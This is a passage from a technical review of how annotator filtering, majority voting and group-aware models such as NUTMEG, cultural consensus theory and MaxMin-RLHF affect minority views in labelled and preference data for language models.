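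The filters also reduced the variety of answers. Fleisig and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives an item the same answer and highest when all answers are equally common. Average entropy generally fell as MACE, kappa and CrowdTruth removed more people, and it fell fastest under CrowdTruth, even though that method allows for ambiguity. A fall in entropy is not always a loss, because removing people who click at random also lowers it.

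A better test of harm is the gap, for each item, between the average rating of the annotators who remain after filtering and the average rating of all genuine annotators. Fleisig and colleagues found that every method eventually widened this gap, which a perfect filter would bring to zero. On the survey, the gap changed little until a filter had removed about 5% of respondents, and then it grew. On DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened it much faster than the other methods.

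Fleisig and colleagues therefore advise removing fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their answers alone. That limit is about six people in DICES-350, where 19 annotators were flagged, and ten in the survey, where 40 were, so most of the careless annotators would stay in the data. The advice rests on only two data sets, and a pool with many more random clickers might justify a higher limit.

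The study gives stronger evidence that filters remove the wrong people than that they remove minorities. Its measures show that filters removed genuine annotators with unusual answers, but not whether those annotators shared a view. The original researchers' flags could also be wrong. None of the people they flagged had admitted to careless work, and a filter that caught a careless person they had missed would be counted as making an error.

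### Too uniform, not too random

Many filters rest on the assumption that careless annotators answer erratically. Fleisig and colleagues checked this by calculating the entropy of each annotator's answers. Most flagged annotators were no more erratic than the genuine ones and had similar MACE and CrowdTruth scores. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, had unusually low entropy because they gave the same answer repeatedly.

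The second finding partly results from the flagging method, since Aroyo and colleagues had flagged people for giving every conversation the same label. The first finding is more reliable because the survey's flags came from written answers, and most people who wrote nonsensical answers gave ratings that looked ordinary. A filter can't easily detect someone who clicks plausible ratings without reading the questions.

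In simulations, the filters' performance depended on the kind of carelessness. When Fleisig and colleagues simulated annotators who answered at random, all three methods did better than removing nobody on both data sets. They were most accurate when the number of people removed matched the number of simulated spammers. When the simulated annotators always gave the data set's most common answer, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both sets. MACE identified these annotators perfectly on DICES-350 but did no better than the other methods on the survey.

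MACE can detect an annotator who always gives the same answer only if the consensus answer varies between items. Most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, so a simulated respondent who always chose it matched nearly every answer MACE inferred to be correct and received a high competence score. Sincere respondents, who answered according to their own opinions, scored lower.

Kappa's failure is harder to explain, because a constant annotator has a kappa of 0 with anyone whose answers vary. Possibly the cause is that kappa is undefined (zero divided by zero) between two annotators who both give the same single answer to every item, so the result may depend on how the software handles such pairs. On the real DICES-350 annotators, kappa did about as well as MACE.

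These results are a reason to give less weight to studies that test spam detection only on simulated spammers, which Fleisig and colleagues note are common. A filter that does well against simulated random clickers may do much worse on real annotators, whose carelessness is often steadier or better hidden.

### What a majority vote discards

A developer who removes no annotators can still lose a minority's answers by taking a majority vote on each item. Early evidence came from *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021), which measured agreement (kappa) between each annotator and the majority label. When labelling disgust in online posts, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. In a sentiment data set, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37.

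The racial difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. In these results, majority labels fit some people much better than others, but demographic groups explain little of the difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators disagree with the majority because they misunderstood the task or produced noisy labels.

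The loss can be more serious when the minority is the group that a statement insults. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that this group may be a small fraction of the annotators. The majority then decides whether the statement offends that group.

Majority labels can also contradict each other even if every annotator is consistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. Most annotators of one sentence find the phrase offensive, while most annotators of the other do not. A model trained on the majority labels then has to learn opposite answers for similar text. Davani and colleagues trained a model with a separate output for each annotator and combined the outputs only at the end. On seven tasks, it did as well as or better than a model trained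 on majority labels.

Some discarded answers come from people who noticed something that others missed. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, compared the majority's label with the least-chosen label on posts that annotators had sorted into types of sexism. Five categories that are hard to recognise, including threats, dehumanisation and backhanded compliments, made up 26% of the minority labels but only 11% of the majority labels. The share was 12% when experts chose the final label, so replacing the majority vote with an expert's decision restored little of the lost share.

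Pandya and colleagues then asked how many of these minority answers were noise. An expert reviewed 100 disputed posts from each of two data sets and judged the disagreement valid in 69% of cases in one and 76% in the other. The expert counted a disagreement as valid if they could find a reason for the label, which is a generous test because a random click can land on a defensible answer. In the second data set, most valid disagreements arose because a post fitted several categories and annotators had to choose one, so these disagreements need not reflect any difference in values.

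Keeping every minority label also has a drawback. In the first data set, choosing the least common label raised the share of posts labeled sexist only from 31% to 34%. But a model trained on those labels classified 49% of posts as sexist, compared with 28% for the same kind of model trained on majority labels. Pandya and colleagues recommend removing noise first if a data set has a lot of it, which again requires the developer to tell noise from dissent.

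Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for signs of inattention in the annotators' own explanations. They used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. In the test set, they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive" on 42.6% of the disputed posts. An even spread over the three possible pairs of labels would give at most a third, so disagreement clusters at this boundary, though not overwhelmingly.

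Annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between two annotators by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number that either had. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap above one half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for these pairs and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label, a difference that was not significant. If disagreement came mainly from people who had not read the post, pairs who disagreed should have overlapped less than pairs who agreed.

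This is good evidence against random clicking, but it does not show that the annotators' values differ. Someone who has misunderstood the definition of hate speech will highlight the same slur as everyone else and still choose the wrong label. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, they cannot separate cultural differences from personal ones, or either from noise.

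In their tests, a classifier trained on majority labels matched the majority on 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since three other annotators might have produced a different majority. But when the classifier confused hate speech with offensive language, its confidence still averaged 71%. Training a separate output for each annotator reduced this to about 50%, which is more realistic, but accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%. The researchers then averaged the outputs, which can hide a minority view even if the model has learned it.

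Overall scores can hide these problems. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and kept the labels that three native speakers gave each one. Models erred more often on comments where the annotators disagreed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained for the task had fairly similar overall scores but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra often labelled religious advice about modesty as sexist, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. Training on the proportion of annotators who chose each label made predictions match the annotators' answers more closely on disputed comments but less closely on unanimous ones.

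The same project also filtered annotators before anyone labeled the final data. In a first trial, Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited by country of residence and found that some participants answered very differently from the rest, so they began requiring annotators to have been born in the target country, hold its nationality and live there. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how a particular community judges sexism, but it also means the annotators' agreement depends partly on an earlier decision about who belongs to that community.

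### How developers have screened preference annotators

Developers collecting comparisons for language models face the same choices, and their early papers describe different solutions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave their contractor, Scale AI, about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. They reported that low agreement made quality control difficult, because many pairs of similar texts had no clearly correct answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but leaving out the workers who agreed least did not help.

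OpenAI nevertheless selected annotators for InstructGPT partly by agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria. Two were agreement with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank outputs, and the 75% threshold mentioned earlier was a soft cut-off for both. Applicants also had to write good replies to delicate prompts and say which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI used the last criterion to seek a broad range of knowledge across the team, since it could not legally hire by demographic group.

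If the researchers held the majority's views, a careful minority member would agree with them on 72.5% of the items in the example pool. That person would narrowly miss the 75% cut-off unless the test had fewer contested items than the pool.

Anthropic instead chose its annotators by their writing. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. They later found that these workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Screening by writing could favour people with a certain education or background, although it does not directly penalise dissent.

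*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, described agreement among annotators and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria. Screening excluded about half of all annotations from *HelpSteer2*, a public data set from the chip maker Nvidia. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each reply on a five-point scale, added two more if the ratings were far apart, and kept the three ratings that agreed most. Scale AI also removed the work of annotators whom it did not trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the remaining samples because the ratings still differed by more than two points.

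Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.47 to 0.71, and then to 0.79 after the last step. Weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap weighs sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Part of the first increase may reflect better annotation, because the researchers also clarified their instructions during the project. The second increase came from deleting disputed samples. Wang and colleagues knew that some of the disagreement reflected personal preference, and they chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

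Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, applied similar rules to more than 40,000 comparisons. They dropped a comparison if even the three closest answers differed by more than two points, because they considered the task "overly subjective" or thought annotators had missed something important. The final kappa was 0.89, which they attribute partly to this filtering. If three people prefer reply A and two prefer reply B, keeping the three closest answers turns a 3–2 split into a unanimous one. High agreement after this step is therefore weak evidence of how much the annotators agreed to begin with.

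The makers of these data sets described their filtering rules, but the 2024 paper on HelpSteer2 criticizes most developers for revealing little about their preference data. Meta, for example, disclosed that Llama 2 used more than a million comparisons, but for Llama 3 it gave only a combined figure of 10 million samples for two stages of training. Even when the rules are published, outsiders can seldom check whom a filter removed. Fleisig and colleagues found no record of known spammers in HelpSteer2 or MultiPref, and report that data sets often omit both the filtering method and the rejected answers.

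Most public preference data also have too few answers per item to show whether dissenters share a view. With three answers, a lone dissenter could be careless or belong to a large minority. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a data set in which at least ten people responded to each of 2,582 prompts. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, so researchers can look for people who repeatedly dissent in the same way.

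## Models that allow each group its own correct answer

Annotators who share a view agree with each other more often than those who make unrelated errors, so comparing annotators in pairs can reveal a minority view that the consensus hides. Anthropologists have estimated shared beliefs from pairwise agreement since the 1980s. Ivey and colleagues built NUTMEG, a model for annotation data that infers a separate correct answer to each item for every group.

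### Agreement has to vary with the items

In the example pool, two minority members match whenever both report their group's view or both slip, which happens on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. A majority member and a minority member match equally often on uncontested items but on only 9.5% of contested ones, or about 70% overall. The table also gives the covariance of each pair's answers:

covariance = P(both answer "not harmful") − P(the first does) × P(the second does)

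| Pair | Same answer | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Two majority members | 90.5% | 0.17 |
| Two minority members | 90.5% | 0.19 |
| Majority and minority member | 70% | 0.09 |
| Two random annotators | 50% | 0 |
| Two constant annotators | 100% | 0 |
| Constant annotator and majority member | 68% | 0 |

Minority members agree with each other 20 points more often than they agree with the majority, and random annotators show no such pattern. Constant annotators agree with each other perfectly, but their agreement provides no evidence about the items, because each would have given the same answer to any item. Covariance, like kappa, subtracts the agreement that two people's answering habits alone would produce.

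The correction cannot distinguish a group that sincerely considers every item harmless from people who never read the items, because both give the same answers and have a covariance of 0. To tell them apart, a developer needs to include some items that even a very tolerant group would call harmful.

### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists who interview people about an unfamiliar culture face a similar problem, since they know neither the right answers nor which people know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, proposed a way to estimate both. Their theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently and that all questions are equally difficult. Each person i knows the answer to any question with probability D_i, their competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among L options. Two people then give the same answer with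 probability

P(match) = D_i × D_j + (1 − D_i × D_j) / L

Someone who is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions has a competence of 0.9, as in MACE. For two such people the formula gives 0.81 + 0.19/2 = 0.905, the figure in the table.

An anthropologist can observe how often two people match and solve for the product of their competences. One pair gives one product and two unknowns, but three people give three products, which is enough:

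D_1² = (D_1D_2 × D_1D_3) / (D_2D_3)

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The first of three students matched the second on 27 questions and the third on 25, while the second and third matched on 34. After the correction for guessing, the products of each pair's competences are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70, so the first student's competence is √(0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70) = 0.35, the same figure that the student's actual score gives. The estimates for the other two are 0.99 and 0.71, but their scores give 0.80 for both, so three people give only a rough answer. With all 41 students, there are far more equations than unknowns, and the best-fitting competences correlated with the students' real scores at 0.93. Weighting the students' votes by these estimates gave the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions.

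The theory's main assumption, that everyone shares one answer key, can also be tested. If it holds, a single number per person should explain nearly all the agreement between pairs, and factor analysis, which breaks a table of agreements into components, should find one dominant component. Romney and colleagues applied this test to 27 diseases that people in a Guatemalan town had classified as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold medicine. For contagion, the first component accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. For medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first component. The researchers analysed the other 12 separately, in case there were two cultures, and found no common key among them either. People can therefore disagree widely without belonging to groups that each hold a consistent view.

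This test can miss a small minority. In the example pool, the first component would be more than seven times as large as the second, and Romney and colleagues accepted a ratio of about five among the students as a sign of a single key. An anthropologist who assumed a single key for the pool would score minority members against one that mostly reflects the majority's views, and would underestimate their competence much as MACE does.

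That score measures conformity, although it is called competence. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used the theory to compare ten language models with people in ten countries on questions from the World Values Survey. In some domains, models had higher competence scores than the people of the country. The researchers caution that this means only that the models' answers were closer to the majority's pattern, not that the models knew the culture better.

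### More than one answer key

Later versions of the theory drop the assumption of a single key. Anders and Batchelder did this for yes-or-no answers in 2012, and Anders and Batchelder (2015), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case*, did it for rating scales. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, developed a version for answers on a continuous scale. Each person belongs to one of several cultures, each with its own key, and the correlation between two people's answers is a product of three terms:

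correlation(i, j) = fit of i to i's own key × fit of j to j's own key × correlation between the two keys

The same relationship holds for the yes-or-no answers in the example pool. The majority's and minority's keys correlate at 0.47, so the answers of a majority member and a minority member correlate at 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.47 = 0.37. Two minority members share a key, so the last factor is 1 and their answers correlate at 0.80. The 0.37 could also fit a single key if minority members were often wrong, but they would then agree poorly with each other too. The correlation of 0.80 between minority members is therefore the evidence for a second key.

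Researchers must choose the number of cultures before fitting the model. Anders and colleagues recommend counting the components that clearly stand out, fitting models with about that many cultures, and checking whether data simulated from each fitted model show the same components as the real data. This check is more sensitive than checking whether the first component dominates. In a simulation with three cultures of 20 people and 30 questions, the model assigned all 60 people correctly. When allowed four cultures, it left the fourth empty. Anders and colleagues could recover cultures with as few as six members from 30 questions, but they warn that a small culture, or one whose answer key closely resembles the largest culture's, may not show up in the components.

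Real data require more judgment. In a survey of 66 people about what matters for good health, Anders and colleagues settled on three cultures, with 39, 14 and 13 members, although the third component was very small. Members of the two smaller cultures thought it much more important to avoid genetically modified food and to "detoxify" the body periodically than members of the largest did. One of the smaller cultures favoured animal products, while the other tended to reject them.

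These methods work best when everyone answers the same questions, but annotation projects are rarely organised that way. In the main simulation by Ivey and colleagues, two annotators had on average less than half an item in common, which is too little to measure pairwise agreement. In *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, Gürkan and Suchow (2023) argue that the theory is weak on sparse data largely because it treats every question as unrelated to the others. Their alternative predicts each culture's answer from a numerical description of the item, so an answer about one item also informs the estimates for similar items. They report that it works with sparse answers and on new items, in domains including how healthy foods are and how funny jokes are.

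### How NUTMEG works

NUTMEG instead deals with sparse data by requiring the developer to state each annotator's group. It keeps MACE's competence θ_j, which is the probability that annotator j tries, and guessing habit ξ_j, but gives each item a separate true answer for each group. All possible answers are equally likely at the start. An annotator who tries gives their own group's true answer.

The probability that annotator j gives answer a is therefore

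P(a) = θ_j × [1 if a is the true answer of j's group, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ_j) × ξ_j(a)

Ivey and colleagues fit the model with variational Bayes, a relative of the EM algorithm. The procedure uses its current estimates of annotators' competence to work out each group's likely answer to every item. It then raises the estimates for annotators who match their own group's likely answers, lowers them for those who do not, and repeats both steps. As in MACE, the starting assumptions favour competences close to 0 or 1.

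The formula separates a consistent minority from annotators who always give the same answer, even if those annotators make up a whole group. Suppose every member of a group always answers "not harmful". If they are all trying, the group's true answer must be "not harmful" on every item, which has a 50% chance per item under the model's prior. A habit of always answering "not harmful" would produce the same labels with certainty. Each item therefore doubles the odds in favour of the habit, and ten items multiply them by about a thousand. However, a sincere group that found all the items harmless would get the same low competence.

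The model infers each group's answers without using information from other groups, because each annotator's labels depend only on that annotator's own group and the groups' true answers are independent at the start. Fitting NUTMEG is therefore mathematically the same as fitting MACE to each group separately. This avoids judging minority members against the majority's answers, but it also wastes evidence. In the main simulation, an annotator labelled about 17 items. For a minority member, only about ten of these would also have a label from another minority member. The other seven reveal very little about that person's competence, even though majority members labelled them too and the two groups might agree on most items.

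### Results in simulations

In their main simulation, where 20% of annotators belonged to the minority, Ivey and colleagues varied the share of contested items from none to all and the average rate of careless answers from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG recovered the majority's view as well as the five rival methods. Unlike them, it still recovered most of the minority's answers as contested items became more common. Its accuracy on the minority's answers was about four points lower at the highest rate of careless answers than with none.

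The simulations favored NUTMEG. The simulated annotators behaved as the model assumes, their carelessness was random, and the researchers gave the model everyone's correct group. The other methods could infer only one answer per item, so they had to be wrong about one of the groups whenever the groups' correct answers differed. A majority vote within each group would have been a fairer comparison, but the researchers did not include one. The simulations therefore show the benefit of separate answers more clearly than the benefit of estimating annotators' competence.

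In another simulation, the researchers made 20% of items contested, set the rate of careless answers at 10%, and varied the minority's size and the number of labels per item. The table shows how often NUTMEG inferred the minority's answer correctly.

| Labels per item | Minority of 10% | Minority of 20% | Minority of 30% | Two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 74% | 83% | 91% |
| 5 | 72% | 85% | 92% | 98% |
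| 9 | 82% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 15 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

For comparison, a developer who always copied the majority's true answer would have been right about the minority's view on the 80% of items where the groups agreed. With a minority of 10%, NUTMEG did worse than that until each item had nine labels. But copying would have been wrong on every item where the groups disagreed, so overall accuracy isn't enough to judge which approach serves a minority better.

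### Too few minority labels to check

The low figures for small minorities come mainly from missing labels. If each label has a 20% chance of coming from a minority member, the chance that an item with five labels has none from the minority is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance that it has exactly one is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. A developer needs at least two minority labels to compare one minority member's answer with another's, so the comparison is impossible on about 74% of items. With a minority of 10%, it is impossible on 92%.

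A single dissenting label is weak evidence that the groups disagree about an item if contested items are rare. Suppose a minority member, who reports the group's view 95% of the time, departs from the majority view on some item. If 25% of all items are contested, as in the example pool, there is an 86% chance that the groups really differ on it. If only 5% are contested, the chance is 50%, because errors on uncontested items are then as common as sincere dissent on contested ones. A second minority member who independently gives the same answer raises these chances to 99% and 95%.

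NUTMEG does not account for how often the groups disagree. If a minority member with a competence of 0.9 and no strong guessing habit gives one label, the model assigns a 95% chance that it is the group's true answer, whatever the majority thinks. This helps explain why Ivey and colleagues found that NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when it was rare and underestimated it when it was very common, especially when there were many careless answers.

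When no minority annotator labeled an item, NUTMEG can estimate the minority's answer from other items. It averages the minority's estimated answers on items where the majority gave the same answer and the minority's answer is available. If the minority usually agrees with the majority, this average favors the majority's answer, so the model will miss any disagreement on items that no minority member labeled. To avoid adding noise, Ivey and colleagues left these missing answers blank when they trained models on real data.

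A better remedy is to assign annotators to items by group. Ivey and colleagues advise developers to ensure enough labels from each group instead of just collecting more labels. In their main simulation, which used 2,500 labels, only about 130 of the 500 items received two or more from the minority. Collecting ten labels on each of 250 items would raise this to about 156, but would leave the other 250 items unlabeled. Reserving two of the five labels on each item for the minority would give all 500 items two minority labels. Each minority member would then label 33 items and each majority member 12 or 13, instead of about 17 each. This plan works only if the developer knows each annotator's group before assigning the work and can keep the smaller group's members from tiring.

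### Politeness and offensiveness

To test NUTMEG on real annotators, Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a data set in which people rated texts for politeness or offensiveness on a five-point scale. They reduced the ratings to two categories and grouped annotators by age, gender, race or education, one at a time. They then ran NUTMEG on the training labels and trained a language model with a separate output for each group. They judged success by how closely the model's predicted probabilities matched the answers of other annotators from the same group.

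On politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted significantly better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or all the individual labels, except when the researchers grouped annotators by race. On offensiveness, no method did significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues conclude that people's views of offensiveness did not vary systematically between these groups. When they read the examples, they found remarks that might be sincere or sarcastic, such as "I'd almost forgotten that one. What a gem!", and compliments containing swear words, which some people find offensive whatever their background.

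The politeness result is encouraging but does not show that NUTMEG removed careless answers. Nobody knew which annotators were careless, and any careless labels remained in the test answers. The models trained on majority votes and on MACE's labels had one output for everyone, so NUTMEG's advantage may have come partly from having an output for each group. The researchers also excluded groups that supplied 5% or less of the labels, so the test did not cover the smallest minorities.

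### Learning each annotator separately

A developer can avoid choosing groups by modelling every annotator individually, as Davani and colleagues did with a separate output for each person. This preserves personal taste, such as a dislike of swearing, that NUTMEG would treat as carelessness if the rest of the person's group did not share it. But it also preserves each person's mistakes. If an annotator always answers "not harmful", the output for that person learns to predict the same, and averaging all the outputs gives it as much weight as the output for a careful annotator.

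Jinadu and Ding (2023), in *Noise Correction on Subjective Datasets*, tried to remove such mistakes while keeping an output for each annotator. They point out that one person may label thousands of comments and become tired or change their mind along the way. Their method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple, general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a label that the network predicts badly, and which therefore has a high loss, is more likely to be wrong. The method estimates a probability w that each label belongs to the high-loss group and replaces the label with a mixture:

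new label = (1 − w) × annotator's label + w × network's own prediction

Minority opinions are also hard to predict, so they tend to have high losses, and Jinadu and Ding warn that a straightforward correction can erase them. They therefore added a setting that controls how strongly the network's prediction counts. Higher values push dissenting labels towards the majority. The developer has to decide how much dissent to keep, and the setting does not identify which dissent is sincere. In a hate speech data set, 55% of low-loss labels and 49% of high-loss labels matched the majority, so a high loss was only slightly more common among dissenting labels.

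A group model has a stronger basis for correcting an individual, because it can compare that person's answer with those of other group members. But it assumes that annotators in the same group will agree if they try. If a developer groups annotators by gender but their values differ by religion, each gender will contain a religious minority, and NUTMEG will underestimate that minority's competence just as MACE does in an undivided pool.

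### Mistakes that a whole group shares

Even with the right groups and plenty of labels, these models cannot distinguish a shared value from a shared mistake. In the test of general knowledge, Romney and colleagues' method got only one question wrong, which asked whether the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. The answer is no, but most of the students said yes. The researchers could spot the error because the film's cast is known, but the theory's usual applications have no answer key. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that cultural consensus models assume the consensus answer is correct.

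A model with several answer keys treats a minority's false belief as correct for that group. The two smaller cultures in the health survey may have been wrong about what genetically modified food does to the body, and the model would have identified them whether or not they were. This isn't a flaw for Anders and colleagues, who wanted to describe what each culture believes, but it is a problem for a developer who needs to know whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe.

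Even very high agreement within a group does not guarantee that its members share a standard of judgment. On questions about science and technology, Pothugunta and Lalor found that language models agreed with each other more than people in the same country did. Yet the models' consensus answer matched the people's on only 36% of questions in ethnically diverse countries and 48% in more homogeneous ones. A developer who used several such models as annotators could easily mistake agreement that comes from their common training for a shared standard of judgment.

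In the example pool, suppose the 15 minority members had no unusual values but had all misread the instructions in a way that reversed their answers on the same 25% of items. Every table of answers would have the same probability as before, so collecting answers on more items or from more annotators would not help distinguish the two explanations. The developer would have to correct the misreading and ask again, or ask the annotators why they answered as they did.

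## How annotators are sorted into groups, and how noise can form one

NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as input to infer a separate answer for each group. A developer can form groups from what annotators report about themselves, such as age or race, or from patterns in their answers. But people who share a demographic trait often disagree, and people whose answers fall into the same cluster may have only carelessness in common.

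### How much demographic traits explain

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far demographic traits explain differences between people who rated the same text in DICES, POPQUORN and D3CODE (online comments rated by people from several world regions). No single trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE. Pairs of annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and sharing a trait changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points. In the example pool, by contrast, annotators agree about 20 points more often within a group than across groups, and group membership explains 36% of the variation among attentive annotators. Age, gender and race are therefore poor substitutes for the kind of group that NUTMEG assumes.

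The "ecological fallacy" is inferring how a person behaves from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether such averages help to predict individual annotators. They started from Davani and colleagues' model, which has a separate output for each person, and added a layer shared by all members of a demographic group. They trained it on toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, then trained it again after randomly shuffling people among the groups. Groups based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not predict ratings significantly better than the shuffled groups, and in most cases the shuffled groups had the higher average score. This was a demanding test because the model had already learned from each person's own ratings and may have picked up any group differences from those.

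In a later study, *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 to predict ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. For people whose ratings the model had never seen, knowing their age, gender, race and education barely improved its predictions. These traits did help with people from the training data, but an arbitrary ID number for each person helped much more. The largest gains from demographics were for annotators whose combination of traits was unique, which suggests that the model used the combination to identify individuals.

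Even a weak demographic effect can matter when a developer wants to predict averages. If individual deviations are independent and have variance σ², the average of n people's deviations has variance σ²/n, while a difference shared by the whole group does not shrink. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they prompted language models to reason about each annotator's background. Accuracy on individual answers hardly changed, but the squared error of the predicted average for each item fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Averaging does not remove every error caused by carelessness. If 10% of a group always answer "not harmful", they distort the group's average by the same amount however large the group is.

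### Why the results differ by task

Some reported demographic differences come from the statistical method. Suppose a few women in a data set happen to be harsh raters and each rates hundreds of comments. An analysis that ignores who gave each rating will treat every one as independent evidence about women. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, avoided this by estimating a personal baseline for every annotator. No annotator trait then had a clear effect by itself in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings or in a hate speech data set. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also found no significant effect of gender after allowing for differences between individual tweets and annotators.

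Differences between groups also depend on the content of the items. In POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', so a data set with few such words would show little difference by age. Earlier research described in *Beyond Demographics* suggests that effects are strongest when the text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic posts. Such cases are relatively rare in general collections of online comments. This may explain some conflicting results, but not all. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that demographics predicted individual ratings better than annotator IDs did, and Orlikowski and colleagues could not say what in the data or model caused the difference.

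Annotators with different values can look alike when the chatbot replies they choose between all express the same values. For example, if every reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" is secular, religious annotators cannot show that they would have preferred a spiritual one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between replies written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality is a poor guide to values. Language models, however, mostly wrote replies with secular values. When a model produced four replies to the same prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Instructing a model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%.

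### How MaxMin-RLHF finds groups

Grouping people by their answers avoids having to decide in advance which traits matter. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use this approach to find groups before training a language model for the worst-off one. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. For every annotator h and reward model u, the algorithm calculates how probable the model makes all of the annotator's choices:

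fit(h, u) = Π 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_u(chosen reply) − r_u(rejected reply))))

The product runs over all of h's comparisons, and each factor is the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice h made. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best fits their choices, then retrains each model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping rule. This is a form of the EM algorithm that Dawid and Skene used, except that each annotator belongs wholly to one group at a time.

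The procedure amplifies small initial differences. If one reward model happens to score short replies slightly higher, annotators who like short replies will tend to be assigned to it. Training on their choices raises its scores for short replies further, and more annotators with the same taste are assigned to it in the next round.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the algorithm on two groups of 30 users with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated each user from a written description of that user's preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had placed every user in the correct group, and it did similarly well with three different pairs of preferences. This shows that the algorithm can separate groups in favourable conditions. The groups were equal in size, the developer had specified the correct number of groups, and the main experiment did not include annotators who ignored the replies.

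The method also needs to know which answers came from the same person. Suppose 30% of annotators reject the majority's choice on each of two pairs of replies. They could be the same people both times or entirely different people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, point out that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same percentages. They also object that sorting people by demographics or into clusters means assuming their preferences carry over from one context to another. They instead learn several reward functions that together reproduce the percentage split on each pair, without assigning anyone to a group. This avoids inventing groups, but careless answers still affect the percentages.

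### Where careless annotators end up

Suppose we apply MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm to the example pool, and the hundred people now compare pairs of replies. The two groups disagree as often as before, and attentive annotators make mistakes as rarely. The careless annotators include the two constant ones, who always pick the first reply, and the three who pick at random. Because the replies appear in random order, both kinds match either group's preference half the time.

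Suppose the algorithm has two reward models that have already learned the majority's and the minority's views. Neither model fits the five careless people, but the algorithm must assign each of them to one, and at first they split roughly evenly by chance. Two or three careless people hardly affect a model trained on 80 others, but they noticeably reduce the confidence of a model trained on 15. A less confident model fits random choices better because it gives the "wrong" choices a higher probability. With enough comparisons, all five careless people therefore move to the minority's cluster, where they make up a quarter of the 20 members. The minority's reward model now gives the minority's preferred reply a probability of 84% instead of 95%.

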